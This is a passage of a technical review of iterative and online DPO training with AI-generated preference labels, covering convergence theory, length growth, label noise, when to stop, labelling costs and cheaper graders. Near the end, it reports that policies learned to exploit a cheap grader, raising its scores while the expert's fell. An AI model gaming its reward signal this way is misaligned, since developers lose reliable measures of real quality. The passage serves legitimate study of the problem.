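Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain the advantage mathematically in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They use "coverage" to mean how well the sampled completions represent the features that matter for the ideal policy. Let *C* be a number that is larger when coverage is worse. To reduce the error to ε, a learner with a fixed dataset needs on the order of *C*/ε² pairs in the worst case. A learner that samples each batch from its latest policy needs about *C* log(1/ε), because every update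 improves the coverage of the next batch. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100*C* against 2.3*C*. The proof assumes a simplified policy, large enough batches and labels that follow the true preferences, so a biased annotator could make the policy converge just as quickly to the wrong result.

Fresh completions can help even when the annotator adds no new information. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that iterative DPO has beaten offline DPO when only one fixed dataset was available, which is puzzling because relabelling with a model trained on that dataset can't create information. The benefit is easier to explain in the pipelines described here, because a stronger outside annotator does add information.

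Training can work well without fresh labels at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), cited in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), found that sampling from a policy updated only every few steps worked about as well as fully online training, and much better than offline training. Some completions can also come from sources other than the policy. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) argues that a limited sample from one policy covers too little of the possible text, and that varied candidates matter early in training.

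### The early test with online AI feedback

The earlier comparison of PaLM 2 annotators in online DPO came from a 2024 study in which Guo and colleagues tested fresh labels directly. Human raters compared two policies, one trained with online DPO on PaLM 2 Large's labels and the other with offline DPO on existing human labels for older completions:

| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
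|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The test was repeated on summaries with two related losses, IPO and SLiC. Across the three losses, raters preferred the online version about 66% of the time on average. In a four-way comparison that included policies trained with reinforcement learning on human labels and on AI labels, raters picked online DPO 58% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

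The offline comparison changed the annotator as well as the age of the completions. With the extra-small annotator, online DPO only matched offline DPO on human labels, so freshness alone doesn't explain the result. Another test kept the completions fresh but labelled them with a fixed reward model, which had learned from PaLM 2 Large's labels on older completions. With Gemini Pro as the judge, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with one trained on PaLM 2 Large's direct labels, so the annotator evidently also has to be able to judge the newer completions.

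Online DPO also produced longer answers, although raters still scored them higher than other policies' answers of similar length. Guo and colleagues shortened them by changing only the annotator's instructions. When they told it to prefer "helpful and very short" answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, but quality fell from 4.08 out of five to 3.26, barely above the SFT model's 3.19. A milder instruction gave about 90 tokens and a score of 3.72, which is a better compromise for most uses.

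### The algorithm and its settings

A pipeline with several rounds starts from the SFT model and repeats these steps:

1. Choose the prompts for the round.
2. Sample several completions to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the annotator score them, then filter them into pairs.
4. Add some pairs from earlier rounds, if wanted.
5. Set the reference model and train on the pairs, usually for one epoch.
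6. Compare the new policy with the previous one on held-out prompts, and decide whether to continue.

New prompts reduce the risk that the policy memorises the old ones, but a developer with few good prompts may have to reuse them. The number of completions per prompt may not matter much. Tsai and colleagues tried one, three, five and seven, each time adding an answer from the annotator, and the final win rates differed by no more than about two points. They ran each setting once, and the number of pairs ranged from about 6,700 to 68,800, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sampling more completions.

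The reference model has a larger theoretical effect. Some developers keep the SFT model as the reference throughout, while others replace it with the latest policy at the start of each round. Suppose every round reaches the best solution to the penalised problem described at the beginning, and the rewards stay the same. With a fixed reference, later rounds don't move that solution. With a reset, the drift accumulates, and after *T* rounds the policy is:

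$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much drift as one round at β = 0.033. The annotator's biases accumulate too. In the earlier example of two equally good completions, a mild length bias multiplied the ratio of the longer one's probability to the shorter one's by about 17, compared with the reference model. After three rounds with resets, the factor would be about 4,700. The effect in real training is much smaller, but a developer who resets the reference should consider a larger β or fewer rounds.

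Restarting each round from the initial model is another way to limit drift. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracked personality traits, including misanthropy, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model over repeated cycles of DPO. The traits did not grow stronger when every cycle restarted from the initial model.

### Direct Nash Optimization

In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compare the policy's completions with the annotator's own. The theory behind their method drops the hidden score of the Bradley-Terry model, which can't represent preferences that form a cycle. A completion's reward is instead its chance of beating the current policy's own completions. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that the practical version, which approximates this, is a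 form of iterative DPO.

Direct Nash Optimization trained Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds, each with about 20,000 new prompts. The policy wrote five completions to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo scored them on a six-point scale, side by side with its own answer. The chosen completion in a pair had to score at least 5 and beat the rejected one by at least two points, or by at least one point if the policy had written the chosen completion. Later rounds also reused up to 30% of the pairs from the previous round and up to 15% of those from the round before that.

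The policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.8% to 22.6%, compared with 19.5% for four epochs of offline DPO. Letting the policy's completions win was important, because a version that always marked GPT-4-Turbo's answer as chosen reached only 16.2%. By the third round, the policy's completion beat GPT-4-Turbo's in 32,400 new pairs and lost in 7,100. These counts don't show that the policy had overtaken GPT-4-Turbo, because it had five attempts per prompt and needed a smaller lead.

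One experiment by Rosset and colleagues comes close to isolating the value of training in rounds. They pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them and trained the original model on them for one epoch. The resulting model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 18.6%, four points lower than with separate rounds. On MT-Bench, however, it did better (7.70 against 7.48 out of ten). Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has 805 prompts and MT-Bench has only 80.

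GPT-4-Turbo was the annotator, the source of the example answers, the opponent and the final judge, so part of the gain may come from the policy sounding more like GPT-4-Turbo. Tsai and colleagues repeated the method with GPT-4o in all four roles and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy. The policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% over three rounds.

Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of the method in a separate set of runs. Without GPT-4o's own answers among the candidates, the final win rate was 37.0% instead of 43.9%. Labels alone therefore gave a gain of 5.3 points, less than half of the 12.2 points from the full method. A developer who adds the annotator's answers is partly training the policy to imitate them, so the provider's terms matter more. Leaving out the old pairs lowered the win rate by 9.9 points compared with a matched run. Tsai and colleagues suggest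 that a policy that no longer sees earlier pairs may repeat mistakes it had unlearned.

Each of these figures comes from a single run. Without GPT-4o's answers, the raw win rate hardly changed (40.9% against 41.8%), so that finding depends on how well the length adjustment works.

### Rounds without an annotator

When problems have known answers, a script can label the completions, and the labels stay reliable as the policy improves. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) used about 7,500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each round, Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and a script paired solutions that had the right final answer with solutions that didn't. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds.

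Sampling again after the first round helped more than making additional pairs from the same policy. Two ordinary rounds reached 78.0%, while a single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%.

Pang and colleagues added a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which rewards the policy for making the chosen completion more likely:

$$\text{loss} = \text{DPO loss} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

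Here |*y_w*| is the length of the chosen completion, and α is set to 1. The correct solutions became more likely during training with the extra term, but less likely without it, which the DPO loss allows. Accuracy after the first round was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. The term suits maths, where a chosen solution has the right answer. In open conversation, the chosen completion may only be the better of two poor ones, so making it more likely is less obviously useful.

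In 2025, Tu and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning by running six rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, using 8,000 problems and the same kind of answer check. The model's average score over five maths benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2. Two reinforcement learning projects with the same base model and amount of data reached 48.8 and 47.7, but used more computing. Some of the benchmarks have only a few dozen problems, so the three results are effectively equal. Tu and colleagues caution that DPO explores less than reinforcement learning and may not keep improving in longer training.

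They also ran three rounds with a reward model that scored each step of a solution. To stop it going out of date, they retrained it every round on DeepSeek-V3's labels for the policy's newest solutions. The policy's average score on a different set of benchmarks rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third, and the reward model became better at finding wrong steps. This is a practical compromise when labelling everything with the strong annotator is too expensive.

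### Answers get longer

Length growth is the most visible problem in open conversation. In Rosset and colleagues' runs, the average completion grew from 162 words to 671 after one round, then fell back to 361. They call this spike "wasted computation optimizing towards a spurious signal". In Tsai and colleagues' runs, answers grew steadily over three rounds, from 2,237 characters to 3,786 for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for a second policy, Mistral 7B. Tu and colleagues' maths solutions stayed about the same length, probably because a longer solution scores no better when a script checks only the answer.

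Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, add the difference in length to the margin inside the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Lengths are in tokens, and α is 0.02 (unrelated to the α in the previous formula). If the chosen completion is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 2, and the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen completion is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. With a 100-token difference, a pair therefore gets about seven times as much weight when the shorter completion is chosen, which offsets an annotator's tendency to choose the longer one.

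They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a reward model's labels for three rounds, with and without the penalty, and applied it only from the second round. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are against an early version of GPT-4 Turbo:

| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 characters |
| Iterative DPO | 45.5% | 57.6% | About 5,600 |
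| With length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |

The penalty seems to have made the policy worse by raw win rate but better by length-controlled win rate. It also seems to have helped on MT-Bench, where the penalised policy scored 7.02 and the unpenalised one 6.41. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate was 20.7% with the penalty and 18.1% without it, but ordinary DPO without new rounds reached 22.1%. The benefit of extra rounds may therefore be partly specific to AlpacaEval.

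The penalty needs no new labels, but it treats all extra length as bad. When setting α, a developer should check that answers needing detail, such as instructions with many steps, don't become too short. Changing the annotator's instructions is more flexible, because the annotator can judge whether the detail is useful.

### Useful pairs become scarce

Later rounds also produce fewer pairs with a wide score gap. With Mistral as the policy and about the same number of prompts per round, Tsai and colleagues' filter kept 63,978 pairs in the first round, 50,911 in the second and 27,261 in the third. As the policy improves, its completions' scores move closer together near the top of the scale.

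A weak annotator can leave few pairs to train on because it gives many answers the same score. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that Mistral 7B gave about 80% of its own answers 4 out of 5. They stopped using a judge and instead prompted the policy to write one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth less. They raised the target score for the worse answer from 3 in the first round to 5 and then 9, so that the pairs became harder as the policy improved. However, the policy may not write a worse answer when asked to, and no annotator checks the label.

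Answer-checked training also runs short of pairs, because the policy rarely fails on problems it has mastered. Both maths projects raised the sampling temperature in later rounds to get more varied solutions. Pang and colleagues went from 0.8 to 1.3, and Tu and colleagues went from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.2. Harder prompts are another option. Lowering the minimum score gap also restores the number of pairs but lets in more wrong labels.

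### The annotator's errors accumulate

In iterative training, a labelling error affects the policy that writes the next round's completions. Rosset and colleagues warn that such errors carry into later rounds, and that the only way to fix them is to go back to the round that introduced them.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, measured the effect of label errors by adding them at random. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on a reward model's labels, resetting the reference model each round. With the original labels, the win rate over the SFT model rose from 58.2% to 62.0% and then to 63.9%. With one label in ten flipped, it rose from 56.8% to 61.5% and then fell to 59.7%. That drop could be chance with 1,000 test prompts, but on prompts from another dataset the win rate fell further, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

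Their remedy is to use a weighted average of all the policies so far as the reference model, with weights learned from the preference data. With this reference model and 10% of labels flipped, the third-round win rate was 68.4%. With unflipped labels, the method raised the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8%, so it does more than cancel noise. This may be partly because including earlier policies in the average limits drift. Random flips are a milder kind of error than systematic bias, which averaging wouldn't remove if all the policies had learned it.

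*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that when annotators' preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), iterative DPO can keep cycling between answers. Whether it does depends on how closely the reference model follows the policy and how much of the sampling is on-policy.

### When to stop

The table shows how many points each round added in recent runs and in the four-round maths experiment.

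| Run | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, answer key | Maths accuracy | +17.5 | +4.9 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| Fu and Xue, original labels | Win rate over SFT model | +8.2 | +3.8 | +1.9 | – |
| Fu and Xue, 10% flipped | Win rate over SFT model | +6.8 | +4.7 | −1.8 | – |
| Tsai and colleagues, Llama 8B, labels from GPT-4o | Win rate over GPT-4o | +7.3 | +2.6 | +3.8 | – |
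| Tsai and colleagues, Llama 8B, labels from Llama 70B | Win rate over GPT-4o | +5.6 | +2.7 | +0.1 | – |
| Tsai and colleagues, Mistral 7B, labels from GPT-4o | Win rate over GPT-4o | +3.2 | +3.7 | +4.8 | – |
| Tsai and colleagues, Mistral 7B, labels from Mistral Large | Win rate over GPT-4o | +9.6 | −2.1 | +2.0 | – |

The first round usually gives the largest gain, and by the third the improvement is often small or uncertain. Mistral with GPT-4o's labels is the exception, but its answers had grown to more than five times their original length, and its win rate against an older GPT-4 fell slightly in the third round. Tsai and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 and published them in 2026, so the table is weak evidence about current policies.

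Fresh prompts may let the model keep improving for more rounds. Tu and colleagues reused the same problems, and performance nearly levelled off after three rounds until they raised the temperature. Rosset and colleagues also ran a larger version with about 100,000 new prompts in each of six rounds. The length-controlled win rate rose from 21.8% after the third round to 32.1% after the fifth and 33.1% after the sixth.

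Two rounds is a sensible default for open conversation, with a third if the second clearly helped. The best test of a round compares the new policy directly with the previous one, using a judge from another model family. With 800 prompts, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a 52% win rate isn't good evidence of progress.

Other abilities can also get worse while the win rate rises. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 54.2% over Rosset and colleagues' three rounds, and from 72.0% to 65.8% over Liu and colleagues' rounds. A developer should therefore run a few tests with known answers after every round, and stop if scores fall or if the model's responses get longer without a higher win rate at equal length. Saving each round's policy and labels lets the developer return to the last good round.

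## What labelling costs and how long it takes

AI labels are often not the largest expense in a small project. Scoring 120,000 completions with a frontier model might cost a few hundred dollars, less than paying people to check 900 of the resulting pairs. The cost rises quickly when the annotator model reasons at length or reads many completions per prompt. A smaller model can then do some of the labelling, usually with some loss of quality.

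### The budget formula

The cost of labelling is the number of annotator calls times the price of one call:

$$\text{labelling cost} = R \times P \times C \times \big(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}\big)$$

- *R* is the number of rounds, *P* the number of prompts in each round, and *C* the number of annotator calls per prompt.
- *t*_in and *t*_out are the numbers of tokens the annotator reads and writes in one call.
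- *p*_in and *p*_out are the prices of one input token and one output token.

With four completions per prompt, *C* can range from one to sixteen, depending on the labelling format. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, so a long explanation can cost more than the completion it is about.

The full budget also includes the GPU time for sampling completions, the GPU time for training, and the human checks. The time needed follows the same pattern:

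$$\text{time} = R \times \Big(T_{\text{sample}} + \frac{P \times C}{v} + T_{\text{train}} + T_{\text{check}}\Big)$$

Here *v* is the number of calls the annotator completes per hour. More GPUs or parallel requests shorten each round, but the rounds have to run one after another because each round's policy generates the completions for the next.

### A three-round project

Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter policy for three rounds, with 10,000 prompts per round and four completions per prompt. The annotator scores each completion once, which takes 120,000 calls. It reads 1,000 tokens and writes 10 in each call. The prices and speeds below are illustrative, so a real estimate needs current ones.

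At assumed frontier-model prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input costs $600 and the output $30. Iterative DPO doesn't need labels immediately, so the developer can use a batch service. The OpenAI service that Hakimi and colleagues used for their TikTok comments charges half the standard rate and returns results within 24 hours. A similar discount would lower the total from $630 to $315.

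Hakimi and colleagues quote a rental rate of $2.79 per hour for an A100 GPU. They ran Qwen3.5-122B, a self-hosted open model, on four of these GPUs and labelled about 10,400 TikTok comments per GPU-hour without reasoning. A typical completion is longer than a TikTok comment, so 3,000 calls per GPU-hour is a more cautious assumption. At that rate, the labels take 40 GPU-hours and cost $112.

The table also includes 10 GPU-hours for sampling, 48 for training, and a human audit of 300 pairs per round. The audit costs $1.40 per pair, which is what Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) paid for three native English speakers to judge each pair in *TS-Align*. In the reasoning columns, the annotator writes 500 tokens per call instead of 10, and the self-hosted model runs at a tenth of its speed without reasoning.

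| | API | API with reasoning | Own server | Own server with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | $315 | $1,050 | $112 | $1,116 |
| Sampling | $28 | $28 | $28 | $28 |
| Training | $134 | $134 | $134 | $134 |
| Human audit | $1,260 | $1,260 | $1,260 | $1,260 |
| Total | $1,737 | $2,472 | $1,534 | $2,538 |

The human audit is the largest cost in every column. Without reasoning, running the open model saves about $200, but the engineer's time to set up the server could easily cost that much. Cost is therefore a weak reason to self-host at this scale, although control over the data and the model may still justify it.

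On a four-GPU server, labelling takes a little over three hours per round without reasoning and about 33 hours with it. The batch service may take up to a day per round, with or without reasoning. A three-round project could therefore finish within a week if the human auditors are available when each batch of pairs is ready.

Labelling cost and time rise with the number of calls per prompt. If the developer sampled 30 completions instead of four and scored each on four aspects, the API bill without reasoning would rise thirtyfold, to $9,450. Melikidze and colleagues worked at about this scale, with 30 completions for each of roughly 60,000 prompts. Scoring all of them on four aspects would take 7.2 million calls. At the 12,000 samples an hour they report without reasoning, that would be 600 hours of labelling, if one sample means one call. Using their rules to pick two completions per prompt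 before labelling reduces this to 480,000 calls, or 40 hours.

### What researchers have paid

Published prices per label cover several years and very different tasks:

| Source and item | Date | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, pair of summaries | 2023 | $0.06 | $0.67 |
| Li and colleagues, pair of completions | 2024 | About ¥0.01 | ¥6.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, one "instance" | 2024 | $0.0005 | $0.30 |
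| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, pair of completions | 2025 | – | $0.10–0.70 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, short comment | Late 2025 | $0.001 | $0.08 |

Lee and colleagues labelled with PaLM 2 but priced the work at GPT-4's rates, then $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Their prompt averaged 830 tokens and the annotator's explanation averaged 61. Each pair needed two calls, one for each order of the summaries, which brings the estimate to $0.057 per pair. They based the human figure on a Google Cloud service's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words, for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words.

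The comparison leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling. It may also understate the AI cost, because the model reads the prompt twice for each order, once to write its explanation and once to give its verdict. If a provider charged for both passes, an AI label would cost about $0.11, which is about a sixth as much as a human label rather than less than a tenth. The gap has widened since then. At the illustrative prices in the worked project, the original two calls would cost about one cent.

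Li and colleagues report the cost of labelling one prompt with nine completions, which form 36 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost ¥0.32 per prompt with ordinary comparisons and ¥0.35 with the staged method that checks answers against a key. They put human labelling at about ¥150 per prompt, but 36 pairs at their stated price of ¥6.3 per pair would cost ¥227. On either figure, human labelling cost hundreds of times more, partly because three people judged each pair.

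The staged labels cost 9% more than ordinary ones and raised accuracy across all the tasks from 58.6% to 68.4%, which was excellent value. By the earlier rule for narrow pairs, which assumes random errors, one staged label was worth about 4.6 ordinary ones. Someone may have to write the answer key first, but a developer with a small budget should look for cheap ways to improve accuracy before buying more labels.

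Hakimi and colleagues provide the most recent prices. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each, using about 8.1 million input tokens and 2.1 million output tokens. People labelled 5,000 comments for $416, including the recruitment platform's fee. Some comments had several annotators, so the $416 covered 8,150 judgements at about five cents each.

The same study shows that an open model is not always cheaper. On rented GPUs, labelling the full set with Qwen3.5-122B would have cost about $7 without reasoning and $73 with it, compared with $28 for GPT-5.2. In three of four cases, classifiers trained on Qwen's labels with reasoning were also slightly worse than those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. A team that already owns the hardware would pay only for electricity, but could not use the GPUs for other work during labelling.

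A few unfinished outputs can use a disproportionate share of the computing time. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 reached its limit of 16,384 tokens on 136 comments without giving a usable answer. These failures used about 2.2 million tokens, slightly more than GPT-5.2 wrote for the entire dataset. A lower limit, with unfinished outputs treated as missing, would save money, but the developer would first need to check how many good labels need more reasoning than it allows.

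### How long people take

Collecting human labels can delay an iterative pipeline even when the developer can afford them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that each pair took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the whole effort lasted about nine months. At that pace, labelling 10,000 pairs for one round of DPO would pause training for three to five weeks.

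Simple preferences that need no fact-checking are faster to collect. For questions with objective answers, the Skywork developers had language models check every completion in advance, so annotators no longer had to query a model for each one. The estimated cost per label may be slightly low because some of the paper's authors helped without pay.

Zhang and colleagues list a human labelling speed of 0.027 labels a second, or one every 37 seconds, taken from the AlpacaEval project. At this rate, labelling 30,000 pairs would take about 13 days of continuous work, or nearly eight 40-hour weeks for one person, and cost $9,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 0.55 labels a second, would take about 15 hours and cost $14. Its speed suggests that requests were sent one at a time, so sending them in parallel would probably be much faster.

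### Falling prices

Prices for AI labels soon go out of date. Hakimi and colleagues describe their costs as a snapshot of late-2025 prices. If the price of labels of a given quality fell tenfold in a year, the $315 bill in the worked project would fall to about $32.

A developer may not see that saving, because the policy improves too and needs a stronger annotator, which costs more than last year's model does now. Human wages also don't fall nearly as fast as model prices, so human checks will probably take up a growing share of the budget. The developer shouldn't cut them just because they have become the largest item.

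### Screening with a small reward model

*TS-Align* describes a way to use an expensive annotator on only a few of the completions. Zhang and colleagues used a small reward model, built on the 370-million-parameter RoBERTa-Large, to read everything. A larger one, UltraRM, with 13 billion parameters, read only the two completions that the small model selected. The policy was Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model. Each round had these steps:

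1. The policy writes 16 completions to each of 30,000 prompts, 480,000 in total.
2. The small reward model scores all 16 completions and selects the highest and the lowest.
3. The large reward model scores those two and reverses their order if it disagrees.
4. The policy trains on the resulting pairs with DPO, plus a small supervised fine-tuning term.
5. The small reward model trains on the same pairs, along with the data from earlier rounds, so that its choices become more like the large model's.

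The small model had first been trained on 40,000 human-labelled pairs. To keep it from forgetting them, Zhang and colleagues gave each batch of data its own adapter, a small set of extra weights, and averaged the adapters after training.

The experiment ran for two rounds and compared the method with several alternatives. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained policy to the original one, averaged over seven test sets.

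| Source of labels | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward model only | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| Small model screens, large model re-ranks | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Large reward model only | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo compares two completions | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| Existing human labels, offline DPO | 60.4% | – |

Re-ranking alone seems to have helped very little. In the first round, both pipelines that used the small model had the same version of it, and differed only in whether the large model re-ranked its choices. Re-ranking added 0.65 points, which could be chance. The 2.8-point advantage in the second round also reflects the small model's extra training, because the small-only pipeline kept its reward model fixed. Updating the screening model may therefore matter more than re-ranking its choices.

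This makes sense because the large model can correct a pair ranked in the wrong order but can't recover a better completion that the small model didn't select. If the small model selects two mediocre answers out of 16, the pair is still mediocre after the large model re-ranks it.

GPT-3.5 did worse than the much smaller reward model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-3.5 having compared only two completions per prompt, which made the differences in quality within pairs smaller. Finding the best and worst of 16 completions through pairwise comparisons takes at least 22 calls per prompt, assuming consistent verdicts. For 30,000 prompts, that would have cost about $300 and taken two weeks at the listed speed. A fast reward model can make up for weaker judgement by scoring more completions.

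Training the small model on the large one's choices also passed on a serious weakness. UltraRM had not been trained to recognise harmless answers, and its choices matched people's on only 39.4% of pairs in a harmlessness test, worse than chance. Over two rounds, the small model's score on that test fell from 57.1% to 48.6%, while its average on the helpfulness tests rose from 54.8% to 61.1%. A developer who updates a screening model this way needs to test it separately on safety after every round.

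The finished small model could also label for other policies. Zhang and colleagues used its labels for one round of DPO on a Mistral 7B model. The trained policy beat its starting point 70.4% of the time, about the same as Zephyr's 70.6% with GPT-4's labels. Labels from the original small model, before any training from UltraRM, had already produced a 69.6% win rate.

### When screening saves enough

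The saving depends on how much cheaper the small model is and how many completions it screens. If one small-model score costs *c*_s, one large-model score costs *c*_t, and there are *K* completions per prompt, then:

$$\frac{\text{cost with screening}}{\text{cost without}} = \frac{c_s}{c_t} + \frac{2}{K}$$

In *TS-Align* itself, screening saved a modest amount of time. The small model processed 23.2 instances a second and the large one 14.6, so each score from the small model took 63% as long. With 16 completions, screening took 75% of the time that the large model would have needed alone. If an "instance" is one scored completion, which the paper does not specify, screening cut the labelling time per round from 9.1 hours to 6.9. But the final win rate was 2.4 points lower with screening.

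Using fewer prompts would have been a simpler way to save time. In a separate test with the large reward model as the annotator, Zhang and colleagues found little improvement on most test sets when they went from 18,000 prompts to 30,000. Scoring 16 completions for each of 18,000 prompts with the large model alone would have taken about 5.5 hours, less time than screening all 30,000. Using 18,000 prompts would also have reduced sampling and training time by 40%. They compared the prompt counts in only one round, so the result may not hold for later rounds.

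Screening becomes much more attractive when the strong annotator is a frontier model. The table shows the saving on labelling for different combinations:

| Cost of a small-model score, relative to the large model | 4 completions | 16 completions | 30 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63%, as in *TS-Align* | Costs 13% more | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 40% | 78% | 83% |
| 1% | 49% | 87% | 92% |

With four completions per prompt, screening can save at most half the API bill, because the strong annotator still reads two of the four. For the worked project, that is about $160 of $315, which hardly justifies running a second model.

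With 16 completions per prompt, the same project would need 480,000 scores, costing $1,260 without reasoning and $4,200 with it. Screening would reduce the cost of the frontier model to about $158 or $525, plus a few GPU-hours for the small model. Saving $1,100 may not justify a weaker policy if the developer trains only one. The case for screening is stronger with a reasoning annotator, where it saves almost $3,700, particularly for a team that trains many policies.

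The loss of quality could also be smaller now. RoBERTa-Large initially agreed with people on an average of only 56.5% of pairs, compared with 62.5% for UltraRM. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a reward model with only 0.6 billion parameters averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks, about the same as GPT-4o's 70.4. Lee and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well it trains a policy, but these scores suggest that a small model can now screen much better.

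A developer can test a small screening model before relying on it. The strong annotator scores every completion for 500 prompts, and the developer checks how often the small model's choices fall near the top and bottom of the strong annotator's ranking. If the small model often ranks the best completion second or third, the strong annotator could score the small model's top three and bottom three instead of only its first and last choices. With 16 completions per prompt, this still avoids ten of the 16 expensive scores.

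### Using a few expert judgements to train a cheaper grader

Screening still sends two completions per prompt to the strong annotator. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes a method that sends far fewer. The strong model judges a sample of the policy's completions, a cheaper grader learns from those judgements, and the grader then scores the rest. Ye and Benton used reinforcement learning (GRPO), so their savings may not carry over exactly to DPO.

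The two tasks tested had no checkable answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both tasks, the cheap grader started as a copy of the policy.

Training directly on the expert's scores, the baseline for comparison, took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Training on the cheap grader's scores, without training the grader itself, achieved 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans. The policies soon learned to exploit the grader, and the expert's scores began to fall while the grader's kept rising.

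In the most successful version, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the grader on the expert's complete written judgements, including the reasons for each score. Every few hundred training steps, they collected judgements on the policy's newest completions and fine-tuned the grader again. The table compares the results with those from training directly on the expert's scores.

| Task and amount of expert data | Share of the gain | Reduction in expert judgements |
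|---|---|---|
| Stories, 20,000 judgements at first and 10,000 per update | 100% | 3 times |
| Stories, 3,000 at first and 1,500 per update | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Research plans, fine-tuned grader | 100% | 10 times |

When Ye and Benton trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, without the written reasons, the policy began exploiting it within 200 steps of every update, even though they used as much data as in the first row. A grader trained from the written reasons alone did as well as one trained from both. Using only written reasons could also help with human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with an answer than to score it consistently.

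Changing only the grader's prompt was less effective. The expert model wrote each scoring guide from about ten judged examples, and Ye and Benton tried several guides and chose the best. For stories, this achieved up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert judgements, a 50-fold reduction. Ye and Benton used most of those judgements to choose between prompts and to check whether the policy had begun to exploit the grader. For research plans, the guides did no better than the original prompt.

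Ye and Benton also tried selecting the most informative completions for the expert, such as those on which the cheap grader's scores varied most. In their tests with prompts and scoring guides, this worked no better than choosing at random. Random selection is also simpler, and the same sample can be used to estimate how often the grader is wrong.

The potential saving is large when each expert judgement is expensive. Opus 4.5 could use up to 32,000 reasoning tokens per judgement. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, the reasoning alone would cost up to $0.80 per judgement, or $80,000 for 100,000 judgements. A tenfold reduction would save up to $72,000, minus the cost of fine-tuning and running the grader. In the worked project, a label costs about a quarter of a cent, so preparing a grader would be a poor use of an engineer's time, even if it took only 3,000 judgements.

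The evidence is still limited because Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and used a strong model in place of the human expert. Real experts disagree with each other more, which could make their judgements harder for a small grader to learn. The expert model also measured the final gains, so a grader that copied its biases would have looked successful.

An iterative DPO pipeline could use the same idea with little change. In each round, the strong annotator would judge and explain a random sample of new completions, and the developer would fine-tune the grader on those explanations before using it to label the rest. Tu and colleagues kept their maths reward model up to date in a similar way. For open conversation, the developer would still need to compare the resulting policy with one trained on the strong annotator's labels, at least for the first round, to measure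 how much quality the policy loses when the cheaper grader labels the data.
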